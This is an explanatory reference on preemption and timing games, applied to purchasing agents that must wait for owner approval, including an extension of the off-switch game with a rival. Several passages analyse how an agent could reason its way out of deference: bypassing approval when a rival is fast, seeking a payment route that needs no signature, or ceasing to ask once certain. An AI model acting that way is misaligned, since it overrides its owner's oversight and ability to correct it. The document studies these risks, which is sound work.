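# Preemption games and agents that wait for human approval

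## What is a preemption game, and why would an agent wait for approval?

A preemption game is a contest over when to act. Each player would gain by waiting, up to a point, but whoever acts first takes most of the gains. Economists use these games to study when firms adopt new machines, invest or enter markets. Software agents that buy, bid or trade for their owners can face the same situation. A common safeguard is to have these agents ask a human before taking an irreversible action, but stopping to ask gives their rivals time to act first.

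Suppose two workshops each use a software agent to buy spare parts, and a dealer offers a single lot of discontinued pump parts. The dealer cuts the price every day, steeply at first and then by less. Meanwhile the workshops are slowly retiring their pumps, so the parts become a little less useful to them. Buying on day 0 would cost either workshop $3,600 more than the parts are worth to it. Buying on day 2 would break even, and buying on day 10 would bring a gain of $6,400, the most that any day offers. By day 18 the gain is back to zero. (The figures are invented. They follow the curve 6,400 − 100(t − 10)², with t in days and all amounts valued at day 0.)

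Agent B may buy at any time. Agent A must first show the offer to its owner, who wants to see that day's price and parts list and who answers when she gets to it. Agent A is a deferential agent, which means it does not act until a human has approved the action. Agent B is a non-waiting rival. An arrangement in which one side waits and the other does not is called unilateral deference.

### Leading, following and tying

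In a timing game, each player decides only when to act. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, define the two-player version by three payoffs. A player who acts first, at time t, gets the leader payoff L(t), and the rival gets the follower payoff F(t), which includes whatever it can still earn by acting later. If both act at t, each gets the simultaneous payoff M(t). All three payoffs are valued at time 0, so they already include any discount for delay. A player's plan may also depend on news, such as a drop in the price, and the payoffs are then averages over the possible news.

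In the pump-parts case, F(t) is zero every day because there is only one lot. L(t) is the curve that peaks on day 10. If both orders arrive at the same instant, the dealer tosses a coin, so M(t) is half of L(t).

The preemption time T1 is the earliest time at which leading pays as much as following, L(T1) = F(T1), which here is day 2. Before then, an agent would rather the other one bought first. The solo optimum T2 is when an agent would buy if no rival could act first, which here is day 10. The rent is what an agent gains over the follower payoff by acting first at a good time, and it is $6,400 for a purchase on day 10. If neither agent needed approval, each would have a reason to buy slightly before the other, moving the purchase from day 10 towards day 2. Economists call the resulting loss rent dissipation.

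Much of the literature concerns firms adopting a new machine, where the slower firm can still adopt later, and there the follower's curve is not flat. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, traces this work to a model that Reinganum published in 1981. Two firms start with equal profits. The first to install the machine earns more, partly at the other's expense, and once both have it each earns less than the sole adopter did but more than at the start. The cost of installing it falls over time, ever more slowly. (Hoppe's symbols differ: her T1* is the peak of L, which corresponds to T2.)

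*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2018) plots the curves for a later version of this model. At first F lies above L, since an early adopter overpays while its rival can wait for a lower price. L rises above F at T1 and stays there for a while, during which each firm wants to lead. M lies below both. Much later, the machine is so cheap that the second firm would install it as soon as the first did. From then on, it makes no difference who leads, and the three curves merge and decline together.

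Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, this must also hold from every point the game could reach, including points the plans would never lead to. This stricter condition rules out threats that nobody would carry out, such as a firm's threat to install a machine at a ruinous price as soon as its rival installs one.

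Whether firms commit to their adoption dates in advance affects whether the first adopter does better than the second. In Reinganum's model, firms commit at the outset, and in equilibrium the first adopter ends up better off. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped the commitment and found that the threat of preemption leaves two firms with equal payoffs, a result known as rent equalization.

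### When the last to give in wins

*Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of timing game by how players are affected by the passage of time and the order in which they move. In a preemption game, players benefit as time passes but are hurt when others move before them. In the paper's example, "grab the dollar", money lies on a table and the pot grows by one unit each period. Each player wants a large pot but also wants to be the one who takes it. The earliest studies, which the RAND Corporation started with a conference in 1949, dealt with duels in which a shot becomes more accurate as the duellists draw closer.

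In a war of attrition, by contrast, delay hurts everyone and a player gains when others move first. Park and Smith credit the formal version to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who in 1974 described two animals fighting over fallen prey. Fighting hurts both, and the first to give up loses. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) explain in *The War of Attrition* that each player prefers to wait if the other is about to move, but a player who has to move first would rather do so sooner than later. The two workshops would be in this position if they shared a well and its pump had failed. Every day without water would hurt both, and each would hope that the other paid for the repair.

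Having to ask its owner slows Agent A down. This is a handicap when there is one lot to win, but it could be an advantage at the shared well, since the other workshop may tire of waiting and pay.

Hurry alone does not make a contest a preemption game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two technology developers, such as AI companies, whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if the other stops too. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, each wants to stop second, and the contest becomes a war of attrition. A change in payoffs can also turn a preemption game into a war of attrition, or the reverse. In a model Hoppe describes, two firms developing a new product race to enter the market when development mainly takes time, and hold back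 when it mainly takes money.

### The off-switch game

The standard formal account of why an agent would ask a human, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), does not include rivals. It analyzes when a robot would leave its own off switch alone. Most goals give a robot some reason to disable the switch, because a robot that is off achieves nothing. In the game, the robot works for a human's benefit but is unsure how much the human would value a proposed action. The human knows this value, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

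The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U,0)]. A robot that does not ask must decide using only its average estimate of U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U],0). Waiting is never worse, because max(U,0) is at least U and at least 0 in every case, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

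Agent A's decision on day 10 has this form if the $6,400 is an average. Suppose the parts have an 80% chance of fitting the workshop's pumps, for a gain of $10,000, and a 20% chance of not fitting, for a loss of $8,000. The owner can tell from the parts list whether they fit.

| Agent A's choice on day 10 | Parts fit (80%) | Parts do not fit (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | +$10,000 | −$8,000 | $6,400 |
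| Drop the purchase | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ask, and buy if the owner agrees | +$10,000 | $0 | $8,000 |

Asking is worth $1,600 more than buying at once, which is the expected loss that the owner's refusal prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. Asking helps only if the owner's answer carries information. If the owner refused at random, asking would block some good purchases along with the bad ones. An agent that is already certain of U gains nothing from a rational owner's reply.

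Real owners make mistakes, so the agent has to weigh its own confidence against the owner's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a general formula for this. In the pump parts example, if the owner answers correctly with probability p whether or not the parts fit, the formula gives asking an expected value of 9,600p − 1,600 dollars. That exceeds the $6,400 expected from acting without asking only if the owner is right more than five times in six.

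*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) analyses a case where the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the human errs more often when little is at stake. Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent therefore has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain about U, and less reason when it expects U to be strongly positive or negative, or when the human is less reliable.

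Even a flawless human is not always worth asking if the agent knows things she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that is about to run code to delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the machine. In the best joint plan, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks about new code. This plan has an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 for the best plan in which the assistant always asks.

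All of these results assume that the opportunity is still there when the human answers, and no other assumption matters more for an agent with rivals. In the original game, a robot that waits and gets permission receives the same U as one that acts at once. Garber and colleagues state this explicitly for their version and note that it amounts to treating human feedback as free. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop the assumption. Each request takes the human time and effort and leaves the robot idle, so the best policy will probably skip some questions. Their example is a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug.

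That is a drawback of asking, and it can be small. A rival adds the risk that approval arrives after the lot is gone. Wängberg and colleagues mention stock trading in milliseconds, but they treat the human's slowness there as a source of wrong decisions, not late ones. If the chances are constant over time, two rates describe the problem. The approval rate η is the chance per unit of time that the owner replies, and the rival rate λ is the chance per unit of time that agent B buys. In the off-switch game, λ is in effect zero.

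### Calculation, rule and constraint

An agent may wait for approval because it calculates that asking is the better choice, because it follows a fixed rule, or because something outside it blocks the action until a human agrees. An observer may be unable to tell which reason applies while no rival is close to acting first.

In the off-switch game, the agent decides whether to wait for approval by calculating whether waiting is worthwhile. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, notes the advantage that such an agent can respond to human direction "without any dedicated code". The weakness is that any input to the calculation can change the agent's decision to wait. Freedman and Gleave discuss an agent that has learned all it can about its owner's wishes. It has no uncertainty left, so it has no reason to ask, and if what it learned is wrong, the owner's objections will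 not change its behavior. A rival's presence also enters the calculation and lowers the value of waiting.

A fixed rule makes agent A ask for approval whatever the sum comes to, even if it expects agent B to buy within the hour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Carey's work in *New paper*, which includes his case for something similar. He wants shutdown commands to work as long as one small, verified module is correct, even if there are errors elsewhere in the agent's beliefs and goals. Agrawal and colleagues mention designs that rank objectives in strict order. If deference ranks above profit, no amount of profit can outweigh it. The rule does not reduce the cost of losing lots to agent B, and the owner who bears that cost may decide to relax it.

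Rules of this sort differ from designs that only stop an agent from resisting. Wängberg and colleagues list several of those designs, including agents that are indifferent to being shut down and agents that cannot learn that shutdown is possible. Such an agent will accept its owner's decision, but nothing in the design makes it ask for one.

An outside constraint works without the agent's cooperation. The dealer might accept only orders signed by the owner, or the bank might hold the payment until she confirms it. This removes the first option in the off-switch game, acting without the human, but does not change what the agent would prefer. If agent A decides by calculation and expects agent B to buy before the owner replies, it has a reason to look for a way to pay that needs no signature.

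## How much does a rival reduce the value of waiting for an answer?

Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the human replies before a rival acts. If the reply and the rival's action are each as likely to come in one minute as in any other, a short calculation gives the value of waiting. The calculation and its examples are original to this reference and extend the off-switch game, in which an agent can act, stop or ask. The rival here is an outside risk, like rain that may spoil goods left in a yard, and does not yet choose when to act.

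Suppose the dealer offers the two workshops a used compressor at a fixed price. (Amounts from here on are in hundreds of dollars.) With probability 0.7 the motor is sound and the machine is worth 10 more than its price, and with probability 0.3 the motor is worn and the machine is worth 10 less. The owner can tell which from the serial number, but agent A cannot. Buying at once has an expected value of E[U] = 4. An instant answer from the owner would raise this to E[max(U,0)] = 7, because she would refuse a worn machine, so agent A should ask if there is no rival.

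### The constant-rate formula

The owner replies at the approval rate η, so her average reply time is 1/η. Agent B buys at the rival rate λ. The discount rate r measures how fast a gain loses value through delay. The follower payoff F is what the owner gets if agent B buys first. It is constant here and valued at the moment agent B buys.

Let W be the value of waiting, and consider a very short time dt. With probability η dt the owner replies, which is worth E[max(U,0)] on average. With probability λ dt agent B buys, which leaves F. Otherwise nothing has changed, and waiting is still worth W, less a fraction r dt for the delay. Therefore

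W = η dt · E[max(U,0)] + λ dt · F + (1 − η dt − λ dt − r dt) · W.

Subtracting W from both sides and dividing by dt gives

W = (η·E[max(U,0)] + λF) / (η + λ + r).

With no rival and no discounting, W is E[max(U,0)], the value that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found for the original game. In general, waiting beats acting at once when W exceeds E[U], which is the same as

η · E[max(−U,0)] > λ · (E[U] − F) + r · E[U].

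The left side is the expected loss that a refusal would prevent, multiplied by the rate at which replies arrive. The right side is the value lost per minute of waiting, both to the rival and to delay.

For the compressor, a refusal prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. If F and r are both zero, waiting is better when 3η > 4λ, or λ < 0.75η. If the owner takes 10 minutes on average to reply, waiting is better only if agent B takes more than about 13.3 minutes on average. At that threshold, the owner replies first four times in seven, so waiting is worth 4/7 × 7 = 4, the same as buying without waiting for an answer. If agent B also averages 10 minutes, waiting is worth only 3.5.

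The limit on λ is lower for the pump parts. Asking prevents an expected loss of $1,600 but puts $6,400 at risk, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.25η. If the owner takes an hour on average to answer, agent B must take more than four hours on average.

A deferential agent waits for approval whatever the formula's result, so its owner can use the formula to work out how much value waiting loses. If agent B takes 5 minutes on average and the owner takes 10, waiting for approval is worth 2.33 per compressor, while buying without waiting is worth 4.

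When F is zero, λ and r enter the formula only as a sum, so a rival that leaves nothing behind has the same effect as greater impatience. Only the rate at which agent B buys sound machines matters, because the owner would have refused the worn ones anyway.

### What is left if the rival acts first

The owner's payoff from losing the race, F, may not be zero. It is positive if, for example, the dealer has a second, smaller compressor, and negative if agent B's workshop uses the machine to win over one of her customers. With r at zero, the limit on λ is 3η/(4 − F).

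| Follower payoff F | Waiting wins while λ is below | If the owner averages 10 minutes, the rival must average more than |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5η | 20 minutes |
| 0 | 0.75η | 13.3 minutes |
| 2 | 1.5η | 6.7 minutes |
| 4 or more | no limit | any time at all |

Once F reaches 4, coming second is worth as much as buying blind, so there is no reason to hurry. In a single decision, the payoff for coming second can therefore matter as much as the rival's speed.

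If the odds are reversed, so that the motor is sound with probability 0.3, buying blind loses 4 on average and an instant answer would be worth 3. If F is zero, waiting is worth 3η/(η + λ), which is above zero however fast agent B is. An agent that expects an action to do harm therefore gains nothing by taking it without approval.

The general reason is that W is a weighted average of E[max(U,0)], F and zero, with weights η, λ and r. When E[U] is negative, E[max(U,0)] and zero are both above it, so W is too, provided that F is no lower than E[U].

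That proviso matters when a rival's success would cause serious harm. Suppose agent B's workshop would use the compressor to take the owner's largest contract, so that F is −10. Buying blind, at an average loss of 4, is then better than waiting if λ exceeds 7η/6, which means that agent B takes less than about 8.6 minutes on average. Agent A would then buy a machine that is probably worn just to keep it from the other workshop.

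### How quickly do people answer?

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) gives reply times from a working system. Their research group used software agents, each called Friday, to reschedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. Users answered in about five minutes on average at a workstation and in about an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. For these reply times to fall below the compressor's limit of 0.75η, a rival's average time would have to exceed 6.7 minutes, 80 minutes and 64 hours respectively.

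Their model of handing a decision to a person resembles the constant-rate formula. For each possible reply time, it takes the quality of the person's decision, subtracts the loss caused by the delay, and weights the result by the probability of a reply at that time. The loss falls on teammates, such as colleagues sitting in a meeting room, and no competitor can take anything.

Scerri and colleagues show that if the reply rate is constant and the losses from delay do not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. The same holds for agent A. Its prospects after ten minutes of silence are the same as they were at the start, so waiting ten minutes and then buying is never the best plan.

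In practice, silence often means that the person is away. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the owner is at her desk, where she takes 10 minutes on average to answer, and a 20% chance that she has gone home and will not answer today. Agent B takes 20 minutes on average to act, and F and r are zero. Waiting is worthwhile only while the chance that she is at her desk is above two thirds. That chance falls to two thirds after about 7 minutes of silence, and from then on agent A would do better on average to buy without her answer.

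Time limits of this kind caused problems for the Friday agents. At first the agents waited indefinitely, which wasted teammates' time at meetings. The researchers then let an agent decide for itself after five minutes, and one wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. The later design could postpone a meeting to give the user longer to reply, but agent A cannot delay agent B in this way.

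An owner with several agents takes even longer to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager who oversees several purchasing agents and is available in each period with probability a. A question waits 1/a periods on average, which corresponds to the average reply time 1/η. When two agents both need an answer and have nothing else to do, the second waits an extra 1/a periods. In the compressor example, if the owner averages 10 minutes per question and agent A is second in line, waiting is better for A only if agent B takes more than about 31 minutes on average to act, rather than 13.3.

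Asking earlier can save some of that time. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to finish may do best to ask at once, because the answer can arrive while it works. An agent with nothing else to do may do better to search its records first. Their agents need information rather than permission, so they can withdraw a question if they find the answer in past orders. Agent A could also use past orders to judge the motor, but it would still need the owner's consent.

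The owner could also answer faster but less accurately. If she answers correctly with probability p, asking is worth 10p − 3, ignoring the rival. Suppose she can take 10 minutes and always be right, or take 5 minutes and be right nine times in ten. The quicker answer is worth more only if agent B takes less than 25 minutes on average. A fast rival can thus reduce the quality of human review even when the agent always asks.

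### Models with a delay and models with a rival

No published version of the off-switch game appears to combine a slow human with a rival that can take the prize while the agent waits. Some models include one of the two. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, described in the previous section, asking takes time and effort, but the agent has no rival.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round, the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or checks. Asking carries a penalty, but the human's decision takes effect in the same round, so no opportunity is lost by waiting. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, if the agent gains by acting more independently, the change cannot make the human worse off. These conditions include that asking is a burden to the agent, and that a single shared function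 tracks how each side's payoff changes when only that side changes its behavior.

The compressor calculation also counts only the gains and losses of agent A's owner. If the agent's figures are right, buying without approval is better for her on average when λ exceeds 0.75η. But this limit is sensitive to those figures. An agent that puts the chance of a sound motor at 0.8 instead of 0.7 will calculate a limit of 0.33η. If its owner takes an average of 10 minutes to answer, it will stop waiting whenever it expects the rival to average less than 30 minutes. Overconfidence and rivalry both make the agent more likely to buy without approval, and the owner gets no chance to correct either.

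Other models include a competitor but no delay. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, consider an agent that defends a computer network against an adversary and may ask a human which move to make. Any uncertainty about which move is better makes asking worthwhile if the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, but asking is never better than acting alone if the human answers at random.

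This result favors asking as much as the game without an adversary does, largely because the human sees the adversary's move before advising and the adversary gains nothing while the human thinks. In a real network, an intruder could copy more files while the human was deciding.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* gives both competitors the option to wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the values of two agents' actions add up, so that neither action changes what the other is worth, agents that would each wait when alone will also wait when the other is present. A preemption game is far from meeting this condition, because agent B's purchase removes everything that agent A could have gained by buying.

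Their example of a cyber crisis shows why a fixed λ can mislead. Two nations' AI systems detect a threat to submarine cables, and each can act or wait for its government. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does better to wait if it thinks the chance that the other will act is below two thirds, and better to act if it thinks the chance is higher. It is an equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to act.

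The chance that matters to each system therefore depends on what the other system decides, and that decision depends on what the other system expects its rival to do. λ depends on these expectations too. Agent A might estimate λ from agent B's past purchases, but agent B made those while competing with particular rivals. Agent B may buy at a different time once it learns that agent A has to ask for approval first.

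## How early do agents act when none of them has to wait?

The rival rate λ has so far been a given number. To see where it comes from, suppose neither workshop requires approval. Each agent then chooses when to buy the pump parts, knowing the other is doing the same. How early they buy depends on whether they must fix their dates in advance or can watch each other and change their plans.

### Dates fixed in advance

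In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their adoption dates at the outset. Hoppe notes that this amounts to assuming that news travels infinitely slowly, since a firm that never learns what its rival has done cannot respond to it. In equilibrium, the two firms adopt at different dates, each choosing the best date for itself given the other's, and the firm that adopts first earns more.

The difference is starker when there is room for only one firm. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) describes a market in which two firms would compete prices down until neither made a profit. If both must commit to a date, one invests at T2, the date it would choose if it had no rival, and the other stays out.

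The first firm is committed to investing at T2 whatever its rival has done by then, so the second firm cannot keep it out by investing earlier. If the second firm did invest earlier, it would pay the full cost of entry and have the market to itself only until T2. Bobtcheff and Mariotti show that this loses money at every date, so the second firm does not try to enter first.

The model doesn't determine which firm gets the better role. Riedel and Steg observe that players in games like this have to settle their roles before the timing game starts, which is itself a strategic problem.

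### Undercutting, day by day

Fudenberg and Tirole let each firm see its rival's move and respond at once. A firm that has been too slow can now drop its plan, so undercutting wins the whole prize. The pump parts show what follows. (The figures in this and the later examples are this reference's own calculations from the published formulas.)

If agent A plans to buy on day 10, for a gain of $6,400, agent B can buy on day 9 and gain $6,300 instead of nothing. Expecting this, agent A would do better to buy on day 8 and gain $6,000, but then agent B would do better to buy on day 7 and gain $5,500. As each agent tries to buy before the other, the gain falls to $4,800 on day 6, $3,900 on day 5, $2,800 on day 4 and $1,500 on day 3. Each agent accepts less than its rival was about to get because the alternative is to get nothing.

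The undercutting stops on day 2, the preemption time T1, when buying earns nothing, the same as letting the other agent have the parts. Buying on day 1 would lose $1,700, so neither agent would do it or believe a threat to do it. An agent that plans to buy on day 2 therefore has no reason to move earlier. It also can't wait until day 3, because its rival is ready to buy a moment after day 2.

The agents need not live through any of these steps. Each can work them out before day 0 and go straight to the end.

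The parts sell exactly at T1 only if the agents can act at any instant. Suppose the dealer takes orders once a day and tosses a coin if two arrive. The last day with a gain is day 17, when both agents would order because an even chance of $1,500 is better than nothing. Knowing that, both would order on day 16 if the parts were still available, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to day 3. An agent that orders alone on day 3 gains $1,500, while waiting a day offers at best an even chance of $2,800. On day 2 there is nothing to gain, so both wait. Both therefore order on day 3, each with an expected gain of $750.

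If the dealer takes orders every hour, both agents order one hour after the break-even point, and each can expect to gain about $33. As the interval shrinks further, the time of purchase approaches T1 and the expected gain approaches zero.

The same reasoning applies when the slower firm can still adopt later. Hoppe explains that one firm adopts at T1, the other adopts at the best date for a follower, and each is equally likely to lead. Their payoffs are equal because the follower would have moved first if the leader earned more, and the leader would have waited if it earned less.

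This result requires the follower to be ready to invest almost at once if the leader does not invest at T1, even though in equilibrium the follower does not have to act then. Riedel and Steg find this requirement missing from several published investment models, in which one firm leads at T1 while the other plans to enter much later. If the other firm really planned to wait, the leader would have no reason to invest at T1, since its payoff would still be rising.

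Threats to preempt are also less effective when they are slow or expensive to carry out. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) describes a 1988 model by Mills in which a firm must invest in separate steps over time. A firm must then spend money to make its threat credible, and the leader can keep almost the full monopoly profit.

Hoppe cites one piece of field evidence for the preemption motive, Genesove's study of whether American daily newspapers adopted offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In markets where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the presses than papers elsewhere. This fits the theory, since a firm without a rival has less reason to hurry.

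### What the race costs

Bobtcheff and Mariotti give an example with simple formulas for both dates. (It is the benchmark for their own model, in which a player cannot tell whether it has a rival.) Entering a market costs C at any time. A firm that has the market to itself earns a profit that starts at P a year at time 0 and grows at the rate μ, whether or not anyone has entered yet. The discount rate r is higher than μ. A firm that enters first, at time t, gets

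L(t) = e^(−rt) [e^(μt) P/(r − μ) − C].

The first term in the brackets is the value at time t of all profit from then on. Subtracting C gives the net gain at time t, and multiplying by e^(−rt) converts that gain to its value at time 0. The follower stays out and gets F(t) = 0.

The preemption time T1 is when the expression in brackets equals zero, so e^(μT1) = (r − μ)C/P. The solo optimum T2 is when L stops rising, so e^(μT2) = rC/P. At T2, a year's profit first covers a year's interest on the entry cost. Before then, a firm that could not lose the market would save more in interest by waiting than it would give up in profit.

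Let r = 0.10, μ = 0.05, P = 1 and C = 40, with t in years.

| Year of entry | Future profit, valued at entry | Net gain at entry | Net gain valued at year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 (T1) | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 54.4 | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| 27.7 (T2) | 80.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 |

If the firms commit to dates, one enters in year 27.7 and gains 2.5. If they can respond to each other, one enters in year 13.9 and gains nothing. Valued at year 0, entering earlier brings 5 more in profit but adds 7.5 to the entry cost, because the firm pays it sooner.

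The halving is particular to these figures. Dividing one formula by the other gives

T2 − T1 = (1/μ) ln(r/(r − μ)),

which contains neither C nor P. Doubling the entry cost to 80 moves T1 to year 27.7 and T2 to year 41.6, and the race still brings entry forward by 13.9 years. The gap grows with μ and is always more than 1/r, which is ten years at this discount rate. In this model, then, a very expensive project loses the same number of years to the race as a cheap one, but a smaller share of its wait.

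The rent disappears completely because the follower gets nothing. If the follower earned something, the leader would earn the same amount. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) therefore uses a broader definition, in which rents are at least partly dissipated whenever the first adopter earns less than it would with an exclusive right to adopt first.

The idea that competition for a prize can use up its value is older than these models. In 1975 the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that firms will spend money to obtain a monopoly until, at the margin, the cost equals the profit they expect from it. He also assumed that this spending produces nothing of value to anyone else, so he counted monopoly profits as a cost of monopoly to society. Fudenberg and Tirole returned to the subject in 1987 in *Understanding Rent Dissipation*, an article on the use of game theory in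 industrial economics.

A preemption game provides a mechanism for the first part of Posner's argument, in which players dissipate the rent by acting early instead of by spending. The second part need not hold, because other people can gain from what the players lose. When the workshops race for the pump parts, the $6,400 they lose goes to the dealer, who sells eight days sooner at a higher price. In the market example, customers get the service 13.9 years sooner, which may be worth more to them than the 2.5 that the firms lose.

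### When both act at once

The dealer's coin toss keeps the two workshops from both paying for the same parts, but often no such rule exists. For example, two firms may each build a plant for a market that can support only one, and both then lose money. In such games, the simultaneous payoff M is lower than the follower payoff F, so each player risks moving at the same time as the other, as well as moving too late.

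The standard illustration is a simplified version of the grab-the-dollar game in which the pot does not grow. Laraki, Solan and Vieille take it from Fudenberg and Tirole in *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (2003). A dollar lies between two players, and in each period either may grab it. A player that grabs alone gets L = 1 and the other gets F = 0. If both grab in the same period, each gets M = −1.

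Suppose each player grabs with probability p in every period. A player that grabs can expect (1 − p)L + pM. A player that holds off gets F if the other grabs, and otherwise faces the same situation again, so holding off for good is worth F. Players randomize only if the two options are equally good. Setting them equal gives

p = (L − F)/(L − M),

which is 1/2 here. In each period there is then a one-in-four chance that both players grab, a one-in-four chance for each that it grabs alone, and a one-in-four chance that neither does and they play again. Sooner or later the game ends in one of the first three ways, which are equally likely. The players therefore collide with probability 1/3, and each can expect exactly zero.

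Players lose nothing by grabbing early in this game, because the dollar is worth no more later. They lose its value when both grab at the same time. The game also has asymmetric equilibria, in which one player always grabs and the other never does. These preserve the dollar's full value, but something outside the game has to determine which player gets it.

The probability of grabbing is 1/2 per period however short the period is, so in the limit a player would have to grab with probability 1/2 at every instant. No ordinary random choice of a time has this property, because even the shortest stretch of time contains infinitely many instants, and the player would be certain to have grabbed before it was over. The closest ordinary strategy is to grab at time 0 with certainty. But two players who do that always collide, and each loses a dollar instead of breaking even on average.

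Fudenberg and Tirole solve this by adding a second element to each player's strategy. Besides a probability distribution over times, a strategy includes an intensity for moments when the player is sure to act if the other does not. The intensity represents the probability of acting in each round of an endless series of rounds that take up no time. If the two players' intensities are x and y, the formulas that Riedel and Steg give are

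first player acts alone: x(1 − y)/(x + y − xy)

both act together: xy/(x + y − xy).

With x = y = 1/2, each is 1/3, as in the game with periods.

This addition makes sense of the equilibrium at T1. L equals F there, so p and the chance of a collision are both zero in the limit. Each player leads with probability 1/2. If the players somehow reach a later date at which L exceeds F, they may collide, a risk Riedel and Steg call "the price of preemption".

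In the market example, a sole entrant at T2 gains 40. If two firms enter together, each pays 40 for a market that yields no profit. These are the payoffs of grab-the-dollar, multiplied by 40. If two firms both discovered the market only in year 27.7, each would enter with probability 1/2 at every opportunity. They would enter together one time in three and gain nothing on average, so competition would still use up the rent even though neither firm entered too early.

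Fudenberg and Tirole assume that intensities change smoothly from the moment they become positive. Riedel and Steg later extended the reasoning to more cases by dropping this assumption, which cannot hold when payoffs move erratically with the news and is too strict when one player gains more from leading than the other. In the original smooth case with identical players, their method still gives each player an even chance of leading.

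Other researchers avoid the problem by changing the rules. Dutta and colleagues assume that if two firms try to enter at once, only one succeeds. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler extend this rule to any number of firms and stop the clock while one firm, chosen at random, invests. The others see this and can then invest at the same instant or wait. Riedel and Steg object to such rules because the risk of a collision is one of the main features of these contests. For software agents, the right model depends on the market. The stopped clock fits an online shop with one item in stock, but two agents that sign binding contracts with different builders can collide.

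Rapsch's doctoral dissertation, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), traces the difficulty to the definition of a game. Rapsch proves that describing a game by what each player does at each time works only if time is essentially well-ordered. Roughly, this means that every moment has a next one, which is not true of continuous time. The dissertation therefore builds continuous-time games as limits of games that meet the condition. It also extends time "vertically", so that players can react to one another, and learn of these reactions, without any clock time passing. Rapsch uses this approach to address questions that neither Fudenberg and Tirole nor Riedel and Steg resolved.

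### When rivals can wait together

Fudenberg and Tirole find that if the gain from preempting is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms race and also one in which both adopt late, at the date that is best for them jointly.

Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, explains why. Once the machine is so cheap that the second firm would follow at once, both firms may as well wait for the price to fall further. They can do so only if neither would have gained more by adopting earlier, when its rival would have been slower to follow. Late adoption is therefore an equilibrium if and only if L is highest in this late phase.

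Suppose the two workshops are considering a new cutting machine. Each now earns $10,000 a year. If both buy the machine, each will earn $11,000 a year. While only one has it, the other earns $7,200 a year. The machine costs $100,000 today, and its price falls at a rate of 10% a year, which is also the discount rate. If neither workshop ever bought the machine, each one's future earnings would be worth $100,000 today.

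The outcome depends on what a workshop earns while it is the only one with the machine.

| Sole owner's yearly profit | Most a workshop could get by leading | If both wait until year 30, each gets | If they race, first purchase | If they race, each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 98.3 | 100.25 | year 7.1 | 89.9 |
| 18 | 102.7 | 100.25 | year 1.2 | 78.7 |

With a profit of 14, neither workshop gains by buying earlier if both plan to wait until year 30, so waiting together is an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium, and it leaves each workshop about a tenth worse off than if nobody had invented the machine. Waiting together stops being an equilibrium when the profit rises above 16.6. With a profit of 18, for example, a workshop that expected its rival to wait would buy in year 9 and get 102.7, so the workshops race.

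A larger prize for being first thus leaves both workshops poorer. It also makes commitment more valuable. If they had to fix their dates in advance, as in Reinganum's model, the leader would buy in year 9.2 and get 102.7, and the follower would buy in year 16.6 and get 92.4. Even the follower would get more than the 78.7 that each gets from racing.

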